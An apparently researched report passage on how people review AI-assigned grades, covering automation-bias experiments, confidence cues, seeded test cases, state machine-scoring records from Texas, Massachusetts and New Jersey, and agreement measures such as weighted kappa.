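Grading software often lets a reviewer accept a score with one click, but requires a new score, a reason and edited feedback to change it. If each change takes 40 seconds, a reviewer who doubts 30 scores can save 20 minutes by accepting them anyway.

In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, 2,784 people each checked ten emissions figures from an AI. A randomly chosen half also had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one of the AI's. This group rejected fewer figures than the other half, so they missed more errors but wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared in an analysis that adjusted for other factors.

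The extra work therefore changed which mistakes people made but had little effect on how many. It could even reduce the total when AI errors are rare. Suppose that 10 of 200 scores are wrong, and that making scores harder to reject raises undercorrection from 40% to 50% but lowers overcorrection from 4% to 2%. The reviewer then misses 5 wrong scores instead of 4, but wrongly changes about 4 correct ones instead of 8.

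This is still a poor way to prevent overcorrection, because it discourages good changes along with bad ones. A reviewer's decision should depend on the student's work, so accepting and rejecting a score should take equal effort. One way to do this is to make both easy. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether the AI is right and another correct the cases that the first group rejects. Reviewers in the first group would only have to click "right" or "wrong", but every rejected score would need a second person.

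An organisation that worries more about overcorrection could make approving the AI's score take as much work as changing it. The reviewer would type in a score every time, even if it matched the AI's, and name the rubric line that decided it. Neither choice would then be a shortcut, but the whole review would take longer, and researchers haven't tested this approach on grades.

#### Early errors, bonuses and attitudes

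Beck and colleagues also varied the AI's first three suggestions, showing some participants three correct figures and others three wrong ones. This made no meaningful difference to how participants handled the remaining seven. By contrast, He and colleagues had found that people who saw an AI's weaknesses early in practice tended to underestimate it. One possible reason for the difference is that their participants learned after every practice item whether the AI had been right, which may have made its errors more memorable. An organisation probably doesn't need to worry much about which scores a reviewer sees first.

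Offering a bonus also had no meaningful effect on accuracy. Half of the participants could earn £0.75 on top of the £1.95 they received for the task if they were among the most accurate 10%. The amount may have been too small, or the top 10% may have seemed out of reach. People may also have been doing their best already on a task that was hard for them, in which case no bonus would have helped much.

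Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. Beck and colleagues surveyed these attitudes a week before the task and found that they predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Sceptics performed better, though this may partly reflect how often the AI was wrong in this experiment. Participants who hadn't taken the survey performed about as well as those who liked AI, so an organisation that recruits whoever is available may get a fairly trusting group of reviewers. Beck and colleagues warn that AI researchers, who probably view AI more favourably than most people, may miss errors when they evaluate their own systems. It would be sensible to include people who didn't choose or build an AI grader when reviewing its scores.

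The experiment also shows which errors reviewers are likely to miss. Participants caught 82% of spelling or digit errors and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. In grading, the easiest errors to catch might include a sum that doesn't add up, and the hardest might include misjudging an explanation that earns points only if it quotes a number from the table.

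Participants spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds), and about as long when their own decision was wrong as when it was right. A manager is therefore unlikely to find reviewers' mistakes by looking only at how long they spent on each answer.

### Explanations

An AI grader's rationale may make a score more convincing without helping reviewers to check it, as the written reasons did in the experiment with tutors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced with advice from an AI that was right on 75% of the cars. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they rejected was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

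Explanations improved overall accuracy in this experiment because they led people to follow the AI more often, and the AI was usually right. People still did worse than the AI. Even the group with the most information decided correctly on 66.9% of the cars, compared with the 75% they would have reached by accepting all of the AI's advice. With a weak AI grader, the same increase in trust would make a reviewer less accurate.

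Radiologists seem to have gained more from explanations. Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 of them 20 cases each, with either no AI or one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The table compares the groups with AI to the group without it, and shows how often the groups with AI followed a wrong diagnosis.

| What the radiologists saw | Accuracy compared with no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|
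| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| A list of five possible diagnoses, with a short reason for each | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

Where the table gives a range, the two figures are for wrong diagnoses with correct and incorrect explanations. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning got the best results, but they followed about as many wrong diagnoses as the group that saw little or no explanation, so the table doesn't show that the reasoning helped them catch errors. Their advantage seems to have come mainly from accepting more of the correct diagnoses. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step, on 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15, but the radiologists' advantage remained after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this.

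The list did much worse. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five possibilities may look complete, which discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth. Similarly, if an AI grader lists several possible faults in an essay, a reviewer might check those and overlook others.

For grading, the most useful rationale is probably one the reviewer can check quickly. A rationale such as "2 points for the trend: 'the plants in pot B grew faster'" quotes words the reviewer can look for in the answer, while "The analysis is thorough and well supported" gives them nothing to look up. Reading an explanation takes time, however. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, highlighting the important features made the second decision take 1.9 times as long as with no explanation, and describing them in text made it take 4 times as long.

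### Confidence scores and accuracy cues

A confidence score is an estimate of how likely the AI's answer is to be right. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of answers marked "90% confident" are right. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, had 184 people solve logic puzzles with an AI's help. Well-calibrated confidence scores improved their accuracy by 20%, but badly calibrated ones improved it by only 2%. People tended to accept wrong answers when the AI reported high confidence, and to reject right ones when it reported low confidence.

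An organisation should test an AI grader's confidence scores on its own blind-scored sample before showing them to reviewers. If only 40 of 50 grades marked "95% confident" are right, the grader's accuracy at that confidence level is closer to 80%. The software could then show the corrected figure or hide the confidence score.

Warnings can also come from other models. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw two cues. One showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. The other rated each recommendation with a number and a traffic-light colour, based on the average rating from three LLMs from different model families. The physicians who saw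 the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who didn't (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9).

This is one of the more promising results, because the cue appears during the work and adds little reading. But the physicians saw both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The researchers also inserted the errors themselves, and the other models may have spotted these more easily than mistakes that LLMs tend to share. The three models that Corsi and colleagues compared often erred in the same direction, and three such models could produce a green light for an undeserved 64.

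#### When the cue is wrong

A misleading green light can do harm, because it gives the reviewer a reason not to look. Suppose that a reviewer catches half of the wrong scores without any cue. With a traffic light, the reviewer reads the work marked red carefully and catches 90% of the wrong scores there, but catches only 10% of those marked green. If the light marks a share $f$ of all wrong scores red, the share that the reviewer catches is

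$$d = 0.9f + 0.1(1-f).$$

A light that marks 70% of the wrong scores red raises the reviewer's detection rate from 50% to 66%, while one that marks only 30% of them red lowers it to 34%. With these numbers, the light helps only if it marks more than half of the wrong scores red.

The experiment with used cars suggests that people do relax in this way. Some participants saw only the AI's overall advice, while others also saw two partial assessments, one based on the photographs and one on the car's specifications. When the two assessments agreed, people rejected only 25.0% of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5% when they saw only the overall advice. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement was not evidence that the advice was right. When the assessments disagreed, seeing this had almost no effect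 on people's decisions.

People took agreement between the partial assessments as reassurance but did not take disagreement as a warning. Mishra and colleagues therefore suggest showing the partial assessments only when they conflict, and explaining what a conflict means for reliability. Grading software could do the same with a second model, displaying a message only when the two scores were far apart. The message might read, "In our last check, one in four scores with a gap this large was wrong." The organisation would have to calculate that figure from its own blind-scored sample.

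### AI-written critiques

A second model could also describe what might be wrong with the AI grader's score, for example that the explanation quotes no figure from the table. This critique is more specific than a red light, and the reviewer can check it against the work. But it is also AI output and can be wrong, and a false objection may persuade a reviewer to change a correct score. If the critique lists two faults, the reviewer may also stop looking for a third, as the radiologists may have done with their lists of diagnoses.

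Asking reviewers questions may keep them more active. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people who did writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered short questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some answered questions about what would happen if a step in it changed, and some answered both kinds. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort, although participants found the "what if" questions more helpful. Combining the two kinds brought no clear benefit.

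In grading, a critique might ask, "The AI grader gave 2 points for the explanation. Which number from the table does the student quote?" The reviewer would have to find the number before accepting the score. The experiment was about plans for writing, so an organisation would need to test whether such questions help its reviewers catch more errors and how many correct scores the questions lead them to change. It could start with the rubric lines on which its AI grader errs most often, because a question about every line would take almost as long as regrading the work.

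### Rare errors and seeded cases

The AI in this section's experiments made far more errors than a usable AI grader should. It was wrong in a quarter of the cases with used cars, a third of those with defendants, and half of those with physicians, and on four of the seven emissions figures that counted. People are likely to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

One reason is that most of a reviewer's doubts then turn out to be false alarms. Suppose that a reviewer has doubts about 60% of wrong scores and 5% of right ones. If $e$ is the share of scores that are wrong, the chance that a doubt is justified is

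$$\frac{0.6e}{0.6e + 0.05(1-e)}.$$

The share of a reviewer's doubts that are justified falls from 92% when half of the scores are wrong to 39% when one in 20 is wrong and 11% when one in 100 is wrong. A reviewer who keeps investigating doubts and finding nothing has good reason to demand stronger evidence before investigating the next one. This saves time and prevents overcorrection, but some real errors will go uninvestigated. Boredom may make this worse, since the reviewer can approve hundreds of scores in a row and nearly always be right.

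Ordinary review records can't show this decline, because reviewers may change very few scores either when the AI grader is excellent or when they have stopped checking its work. Beck and colleagues suggest that future experiments place deliberately altered items throughout a task to see whether people detect them. Seeded cases test reviewers in the same way during live work.

In this invented example, a team reviews 2,000 AI-scored answers in a week. The organisation mixes in 40 seeded cases with wrong scores and 40 with right ones. The reviewers correct 26 of the 40 wrong scores, a detection rate of 65%, and change 2 of the 40 right ones, an overcorrection rate of 5%.

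During the same week, the team also corrects 52 real scores that a second reader confirms were wrong. If those 52 are 65% of the real errors, there were about 52 / 0.65 = 80 errors, and the team missed about 28. This estimate is rough because it relies on only 40 seeded cases. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 50% to 78%, so the team may have missed between about 15 and 53 errors. Combining data from several weeks would narrow the range, as long as the team and the AI grader stayed the same.

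The calculation also assumes that the seeded errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Suppose that half of the wrong seeded cases had a missing unit and half had a broken rubric condition, and that the reviewers caught 19 of the 20 missing units but only 7 of the 20 broken conditions. If the 52 real corrections consisted of 19 units and 33 conditions, the estimate becomes

$$\frac{19}{0.95} + \frac{33}{0.35} \approx 20 + 94 = 114.$$

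The team would then have missed about 62 errors, more than twice the first estimate. Since reviewers can be much better at spotting some errors than others, an organisation should calculate a separate rate for each important kind of error.

Good seeded cases come from the AI grader's own past mistakes and include its original rationales. A score of 0 for a perfect answer would be too easy to catch. The software must remove the seeded cases before it releases grades, and it shouldn't show a reviewer the same case twice. If reviewers also see confidence scores or traffic lights, some seeded cases should carry a misleading one, to test whether reviewers still read the work when the light is green.

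In the example, the 80 seeded cases add 4% to the team's reading, and experts must also decide the correct scores for these cases in advance. The seeded cases raise the share of wrong scores from 4% to almost 6%, which may make the reviewers slightly more alert. An organisation should tell reviewers that it uses seeded cases, but not which cases they are. Showing reviewers the result afterwards would give them some of the feedback that ordinary reviewing lacks.

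### Dividing the work between people and the AI

With all these changes, the reviewer still checks a score that the AI has produced. Dietz argues in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* that both this and blind scoring are poor uses of human expertise.

Correcting visible scores lets the AI influence the reviewer, and it can also reinforce the AI grader's mistakes, because developers often give the reviewed scores back to it as examples of good grading. In the earlier case, the AI grader got 20 of 100 scores wrong, and the reviewer corrected 8 of them and approved the other 12. If all 100 reviewed scores become examples, 12 of them will be mistakes that a person approved. If most of those 12 reward padding, the AI grader may learn to reward padding more consistently. Later reviews could then look better because the AI grader would be making the kinds of mistakes the reviewer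 misses.

To avoid this, developers can use only blind or adjudicated scores as examples. They should also keep some blind-scored answers out of the examples and measure the AI grader's accuracy on them before and after adding the examples. If agreement with reviewers rises but accuracy on the blind set doesn't, the corrections have taught the AI grader to match its reviewers rather than to grade more accurately.

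Blind scoring avoids the AI's influence, but Dietz objects that it leaves people to do slow, tedious work without support, so they may lose interest. She makes an exception for highly paid assessors, such as those the US standards institute NIST hires for its evaluations of search systems. Her objection is strongest for long answers, since a physics teacher who scores a three-line solution out of 5 needs much less help.

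In her alternative, people decide which facts matter and the LLM searches for them. Experts list the pieces of information, called nuggets, that a good answer to a question should contain. The LLM then looks for each nugget in every answer. People have evaluated text this way for over two decades, according to Dietz, and LLMs make it practical on a large scale.

For the biology question about plant growth, a teacher might write down three acceptable limitations: too few plants per pot, too short an experiment, and uneven light. The model would search 200 answers for these and show the sentence it matched in each. The reviewer could then check whether "three plants aren't enough to be sure" means there were too few plants, which is much easier than deciding whether a score of 4 is fair. The program can add up the points.

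The reviewer may still accept a poor match because the model proposed it. The reviewer can also easily overlook a fact that the model missed, and so should read some of the answers in which the model found nothing. Students may name a valid limitation that isn't on the list, such as different soil in each pot. The teacher would then have to add it and run the search again on all 200 answers, including those already reviewed.

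Dietz's essay proposes a design that she and her colleagues are developing and doesn't report a trial of it. The design seems best suited to questions whose answers have identifiable content, such as short-answer questions in science. It would be less useful for judging how well an essay develops an argument, because two essays can contain the same facts and deserve very different marks.

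## Records from state tests that combine machine and human scoring

Several American states already split the scoring of written test answers between software and people. Their records show which answers reach a person and what kinds of faults still get through. Unlike most of the experiments so far, these records come from real grading, but they apply only partly to the review of LLM scores. The software is an older kind of AI grader, which engineers train for each question on answers that people have scored. In Texas, which publishes the most detail, people also score without seeing the machine's score, so its records provide little evidence about anchoring.

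| Test | Answers that a person scores | Does that person see the machine's score? | If the two scores differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, since December 2023 | A random sample, plus doubtful and unusual answers (at least 25% in all) | No | The human score counts |
| Massachusetts, grades 3–8 | 10% of essays, plus any that the software can't score | Not stated | Not stated |
| Massachusetts, grade 10 | Every essay | Not stated | Not stated |
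| New Jersey, from 2026 | Unusual and borderline answers (about 25% expected) | Not stated | Not stated |
| New Jersey, from about 2016 | Every essay | Not stated | A large gap brings in a second person |

### How Texas chooses answers for people to score

In 2023, Texas redesigned its school test, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), to include at least six times as many written answers. That December, the state began using an automated engine to score them. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state had hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and would need fewer than 2,000 in 2024. The Austin Chronicle later reported a drop of almost 10,000 from about 15,000, which is also a cut of about two thirds.

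Cambium Assessment, which supplies the scoring engine, described the engine's first full spring in the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. The engine scored all 9.69 million answers on the reading and writing tests, and people then scored 28.2% of them. About 10% of all answers went to people at random, and about 16% went to people because the engine had low confidence in its score. Others went to expert scorers because the engine had marked them as unusual, for example because they contained many words that were not in its training data.

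The confidence value is a statistical model's estimate of how likely the engine's score is to match a person's. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) explains that low-confidence answers often lie on the border between two scores. Any answer in the lowest 10% for confidence goes to a person. The actual share that went to a person was higher because engineers retrained the engine on that spring's answers and scored everything again, and a person scored any answer for which either version's confidence value was low.

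In Texas, the human score replaces the engine's however far apart they are, so experts adjudicate only between human scorers. Two people read each essay sent from the engine to human scoring, and each gives it up to 3 points for ideas and up to 2 for language conventions. If their scores differ by more than one point on either, an expert's score replaces both. For short answers, a second person reads a quarter of the sample, and an expert settles any difference. All the scorers first study answers with agreed scores, practise on others and pass a test, much as in frame-of-reference training.

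The engine automatically gives a zero to blank answers, refusals such as "I don't know", answers mainly in Spanish, essays of eight words or fewer, and essays copied largely from the test. No person reads these answers unless someone asks for a rescore. About 10% of essays, more than 300,000, got an automatic zero in spring 2024. The random sample apparently left them out, since it contained 9% of all essays, which is 10% of the remaining 90%.

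Most of these zeros are probably right, because an essay of eight words can hardly earn any points. But if the rule for copied text had a fault, the random sample would not reveal it. An organisation can catch such faults by drawing the random sample before applying any automatic rule.

### How much the low-confidence flag catches

The engine is less reliable on flagged answers. The table shows how often two scores for the same short answer matched exactly in spring 2024.

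| Short answers | Two people | Engine and person |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 84.8% | 87.1% |
| Low-confidence answers | 78.9% | 72.5% |

In the random sample, the engine agreed with human scorers slightly more often than the scorers agreed with each other. On low-confidence answers, it agreed with a human scorer less often than a second person would. Human scorers also agreed with each other less on these answers, so part of the problem is that the answers are harder to score. The LLMs that Corsi and colleagues tested gave unreliable estimates of their own confidence. Texas's flag may work better because Cambium trained it on real matches and mismatches with human scores.

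However, most of the large disagreements on essays seem to escape the flag. Texas adds the two readers' scores together, so the score for ideas runs from 0 to 6. In the random sample, the engine's ideas score was at least two points away from the human one on 9.7% of essays. Among low-confidence essays, the figure was 17.4%. Leaving aside automatic zeros, unusual essays and the random sample, the flag sent 21.3% of essays to people and left 78.7% with the engine. If $x$ is the share of large gaps among the essays the engine kept, then

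$$0.097 \approx 0.213 \times 0.174 + 0.787\,x,$$

which gives $x \approx 7.6\%$. That is about 150,000 of the nearly 2 million essays that the engine kept, while the flag caught about 92,000. So it found fewer than four in ten of the large gaps, which is why a state needs random checks as well as flagged cases.

This is a rough estimate, and a large gap doesn't prove that the engine was wrong. Two trained people gave an essay the same score for ideas, on the original scale of 0 to 3, only 60–69% of the time, depending on the question. With that much disagreement between people, some two-point gaps on the combined scale would appear even if the engine scored as well as a person.

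Other flags can waste people's time. When the engine marked an answer as containing too many unfamiliar words, experts gave it a zero in 97–100% of cases, depending on the question. Cambium suggests that the state might stop sending these answers to people. Sending them a small sample instead would save nearly as much work and would still show if the pattern changed.

Cambium concluded that the system was accurate, reliable and fair, and every question met its criteria in the random sample. For essays, one criterion was a kappa of at least 0.7, weighted to penalise large gaps more heavily. The agency also told The Austin Chronicle that it pauses scoring, has the engine reprogrammed and rescores the affected answers if the engine stops matching human scores well enough. These are sensible checks on the engine's overall quality, but each criterion summarises thousands of answers, so a question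 can pass even when the engine gives a few answers absurd scores.

### What the rescoring requests in Texas show

Texas schools can ask for a person to rescore a written answer. Requests for the reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026, according to *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026). In 2026 the state raised more than 13,300 scores. A computer had originally given 58% of these scores, and people had given the other 42%.

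These figures don't show whether the engine makes more or fewer mistakes than people do. The engine alone had scored about 72% of answers in spring 2024 and accounted for 58% of the raised scores. To compare the two, we would first need to know how many of the requests concerned each kind of score, and the published split doesn't include that.

If 75% of the 64,489 requests were about computer scores, the state raised about 16% of the challenged computer scores and 35% of the challenged human scores. If 40% were about computer scores, the figures would be about 30% and 14%. The 58/42 split could therefore occur whichever kind of score was more likely to be raised when challenged.

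Even the true figures would not be error rates, because schools choose which tests to submit. A school has no reason to challenge a score that looks too generous. The Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events* also sets a $50 charge for each request that doesn't improve the score, which encourages schools to submit only their strongest cases. The engine also sends many of the hardest answers to human scorers and scores the easier ones itself. If schools successfully challenged human scores more often than machine scores, this might show only that borderline essays are easier to dispute.

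Results vary widely by district. Dallas submitted more than 5,100 reading tests in 2026, and 34% came back with a higher score. In KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026), the Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City district reported changes to 144 of 597 tests, or 24%. The rate was 29% in grades 3–8 but only 8% for its high-school English tests. Somerset submitted four tests and gained points on three. Northside used its own statistical model to choose which schools might benefit, then submitted 60 tests from one school. Three of them (5%) reached a higher performance level, which is a stricter standard than gaining a point, so Northside's rate isn't directly comparable with the others.

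#### Whether a rescore can lower a mark

The agency does not allow a review to lower a score, according to *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), a Dallas Morning News report republished by the Longview News-Journal. This rule protects students who appeal, but it also means that ordinary disagreement between scorers can only raise scores on review.

The 2024 random sample gives a rough estimate of the size of this effect. The engine and the human scorers gave different scores for ideas on 46% of essays. The engine's average was only slightly higher, so the human score was probably the higher one in a little under half of these cases, or just over a fifth of all essays. If Texas had picked essays at random, had people rescore them and kept only the increases, it would have raised just over a fifth of the scores, even though the engine wasn't too harsh on average.

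In 2026 the state raised about 21% of the scores that schools challenged, so this figure is weak evidence that the first scores were too low. It doesn't show that they were sound either, because a challenge could concern a short answer, or an essay that people had scored the first time.

In 2025, about 70% of the third-grade tests that schools across the state submitted for rescoring came back higher. In Dallas, 85% of roughly 450 tests did, and nearly 40% of them rose by at least four points on a 10-point scale. In the previous year's random sample, the engine's ideas score differed from the human score by two or more points on only 7% of third-grade essays. Ordinary disagreement does not explain the 2025 increases. Either the schools were very good at finding the worst errors, or something had gone wrong with the scoring of that grade. Dallas's superintendent publicly asked what had happened.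 A random sample of that year's third-grade essays, with separate results for machine and human scores, could have answered her question.

#### The state's defence

An agency official told the superintendent of Alpine, a small district in West Texas, that schools had challenged both human and machine scores. The official attributed the score changes to the natural variation in how people judge writing and noted that districts usually submit only tests with a reasonable chance of improvement. In a July 2025 ruling against districts that had sued over the tests, an appeals court argued that rescoring shows whether the machine and a person agreed but not which of them was right. These are good objections to treating Dallas's 34% as an error rate.

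A weaker defence is that fewer than 0.5% of the scores for written answers on the reading tests changed. A score could change only if somebody read the answer again, so the figure depends on counting all the other scores as correct. Careless reviewing makes an AI grader look more accurate than it is in the same way, because errors that reviewers miss are counted as correct judgments.

In its defence of the engine, the agency also estimates that scoring everything by hand would take four to five times as many people, cost an extra $15–20 million a year and delay the results. These are reasons to use the engine, but they don't show whether its scores are accurate.

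A fair test would draw answers at random, have people score them blind, and count the changes in both directions. Texas's random sample already meets most of these conditions, but the rescores don't. In its description of rescoring, the agency doesn't say whether the person sees the original score.

#### Automatic rescoring near a boundary

Since December 2025, Texas has automatically rescored essays by students within one point of the next performance level, according to a Texas Education Agency bulletin to schools (2026). These students no longer need their school to risk $50 on a rescore. Somerset found that the state had already rescored most of the answers its schools had flagged. Officials from some other districts said the rule had freed up money to submit more tests, and one said their district had submitted tests from students who were two points short.

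The rule has people rescore tests where one point matters most, but only for students just below a boundary. A student who passed by one point gets no second reading, although that score is just as uncertain. If 100 students are one point short and rescoring moves 20 of them up, 20 more students pass. Rescoring the students just above the boundary would probably have moved some of them down. Texas may reasonably prefer to give students the benefit of the doubt, but the rule will raise the results that the state uses to rate schools.

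A different review in 2026 gave extra credit to about 27,200 Texas students. It covered short typed answers, such as a single word, that the scoring engine hadn't graded, according to Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026). Experts might decide, for example, to accept "ferst" for "first". The fault was in the list of acceptable answers, so adding these students to the 13,300 raised scores would exaggerate the engine's errors.

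### The fault that a teacher found in Massachusetts

In grades 3–8 in Massachusetts, a machine scores every essay first, and trained people then score 10% of the essays as a read-behind, a quality check on the machine. In grade 10, every essay gets one machine score and one human score. The state education department's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays* adds that essays the software can't score go to a person.

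In 2025 the software misscored about 1,400 of some 750,000 MCAS essays. A teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed the problem in mid-July, when districts had preliminary results and could report discrepancies. Three essays the teacher had read seemed to have the wrong scores, one by a point and another by two points. The third had a zero, but the district's assistant superintendent told Boston.com she thought it deserved 6 out of 7 (*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*). The state's contractor, Cognia, then investigated and had the affected essays rescored.

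The department blamed a temporary technical issue, but its statement didn't explain why the read-behind didn't detect it. If the fault affected essays at random, the 10% sample of about 75,000 essays should have contained about 140 bad scores, so it was probably large enough to include some.

The scorers may have recorded the right scores without anyone noticing what the gaps meant. If the machine and human scorers normally differ by two or more points on 7% of essays, as on the best essay questions in Texas, the sample would contain about 5,250 large gaps even without a fault, and another 140 would hardly stand out. The statewide average would also barely change, falling by less than 0.01 if each of the 1,400 essays lost four points.

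The assistant superintendent suggested that checking 10% might not be enough. But doubling the sample would double the ordinary gaps along with the faulty ones, so the fault would still be hard to see in the totals. Investigating the most extreme gaps one by one would probably help more. An essay with a 0 from the machine and a 6 from a person can't be a normal difference of opinion, and a few such cases should be enough to prompt a search for a common cause. Even this would fail if the fault arose after the read-behind, such as when the software transferred scores to the reports.

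The teacher had advantages that an anonymous scorer lacks, such as knowing how well the pupil usually wrote. A zero for a good essay is also easy to recognise, even for someone who has already seen the score. Teachers are less likely to notice a 4 that should have been a 5. Letting schools read the essays alongside the scores is still a cheap extra check, provided they have enough time before the results become final.

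The department said the fault affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts. However, 1,400 essays across 145 districts is nearly ten per district, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or count something different.

### New Jersey and the rule for large gaps

From about 2016, New Jersey gave each piece of writing one human score and one machine score, and a second person read it if the two scores differed greatly. Jeffrey Hauger, who directed the state's assessments at the time, described this rule in Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*. In 2025, however, the machine alone scored about 90% of essays.

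In spring 2026, New Jersey introduced a new test with Cambium as its contractor. Cambium's engine scores the writing first and flags unusual or borderline answers for people to score. Cambium expected about 25% of answers to go to human scorers. People may therefore be scoring a larger share than the year before, even though the headlines were about a move to AI. The comparison is inexact because one figure is for essays and the other is for all written answers. The state had made a bigger change earlier, when it stopped having a person read every essay.

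Cambium's software normally scores most of New Hampshire's state test essays, with 15–25% going to people. In 2024 the state returned to human scoring for a year because it had introduced new essay questions that the software wasn't trained on, as Gibson reported in *NH is pausing its use of AI to grade standardized test essays*. The state planned to train the software on that year's human scores. An LLM can score a new question without such training, so a school that uses one has no technical reason to pause and has to decide for itself to check the first answers by hand.

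Under a rule like New Jersey's old one, the number of essays that need a second human reader depends on how large a gap between scores triggers that reading. In the Texas sample, for example, if every essay had received both a machine score and a human score for ideas, about 46% would have gone to a second person under a rule triggered by any difference. About 10% would have done so under a rule requiring a gap of at least two points on the 0 to 6 scale. Under either rule, an essay that the machine and the first person misjudged in the same way would not get another reading.

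## Measuring and settling disagreement between human and model

A rule like New Jersey's can identify the essays on which a person and a machine disagree, but not why they disagree. The remedy depends on the cause. If the AI grader overlooked a sentence, one score needs changing, but if the rubric is ambiguous, every answer to the question may need another reading.

### What a disagreement can mean

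Suppose again that a biology question awards 2 points for an explanation only if it quotes a number from the question's table. A student writes that the plants in pot B "grew about twice as fast". The AI grader gives the explanation 0 points and the reviewer gives it 2. The table in this section lists five possible causes of the disagreement.

| Cause | How it could arise here | Evidence for it |
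|---|---|---|
| The AI erred | The student also wrote "14 cm" in the next line, and the AI grader overlooked it | Anyone can point to the words that earn the points |
| The reviewer erred | The reviewer forgot that the explanation needs a number | The reviewer changes the score after rereading the rubric |
| The rubric is unclear | Nobody has decided whether "about twice" counts as a number | Careful readers split on this phrase, and on similar phrases in other answers |
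| The item is faulty | Some copies of the test have two columns of the table swapped | Disagreements pile up on this question, even for students who do well elsewhere |
| Several verdicts are defensible | The rubric awards 0 to 2 points for how convincing the explanation is | Readers understand the rubric in the same way, and each accepts the other's score as reasonable |

A single answer is often enough to identify an error by the AI or the reviewer. Other causes of disagreement usually become clear only when someone compares several answers, so it helps to sort disagreements by question and rubric line before settling any of them. If 24 of 40 disagreements concern one rubric line, it makes sense to examine that line first.

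The AI grader may also give different ratings to the same response. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings of each response from the same grader.

At least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent rating. Rerunning the AI grader five times on a disputed answer is therefore a quick check. If it returns 0 once and 2 four times, the 0 was probably chance. If it returns 0 every time, the score is consistent but may still be wrong.

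For a whole batch, a statistical model can separate some of these causes. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe one from the UK AI Security Institute. In simplified form, it explains each score by

$$\phi = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{grader}} + \beta_{\text{item}} + \beta_{\text{grader}\times\text{item}},$$

where $\phi$ is the tendency towards a high score and $\beta_0$ is the overall average. The grader term captures severity, and the item term captures questions on which everyone gives low scores. The last term is large when one grader is unusually harsh or lenient on a particular question. If the AI grader is harsh only on question 7, its answer key for question 7 is a more likely culprit than its general severity. Dubois and colleagues demonstrated the method on simulated scores, so it still needs testing on real disputes.

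### Raw agreement, kappa and weighted kappa

Raw agreement, $p_o$, is the share of answers to which two graders give the same verdict. It can be high by luck. If an AI grader and a reviewer each pass 90% of answers at random, they will both pass 81% and both fail 1%, and so agree on 82%. Kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if both graders kept their pass rates but gave their verdicts independently. If the AI passes a share $a$ of the answers and the reviewer passes a share $h$, then $p_e = ah + (1-a)(1-h)$.

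Correcting agreement for chance, as kappa does, can change the conclusion. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), a study of humanitarian situation reports, all four LLM judges reached the planned threshold of 0.7 on raw agreement with human labels, but only one reached it on kappa. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a case with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59.

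Plain kappa treats a 4 instead of a 5 as just as bad as a 0 instead of a 5. Weighted kappa penalises larger gaps more:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = (i-j)^2.$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of answers that got score $i$ from the AI and $j$ from the reviewer, and $E_{ij}$ is the share we would expect by chance. With these quadratic weights, the fraction is the average squared gap between the two scores divided by the average squared gap expected by chance. Suppose the gap expected by chance, averaged this way, is 4, and the AI and the reviewer match on 60 of 100 answers. If they are one point apart on the other 40, $\kappa_w$ is 1 − 0.4/4 = 0.90, but if they are three points apart, it is 1 − 3.6/4 = 0.10.

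In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), an LLM judge matched the human score exactly on 66.7% of items on a five-level scale, but the weighted kappa was 0.84 because most misses were small. A small miss at the pass mark can still change whether a student passes. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for German legal reasoning, therefore reports kappa for the pass/fail decision separately, along with the average difference between human and model scores.

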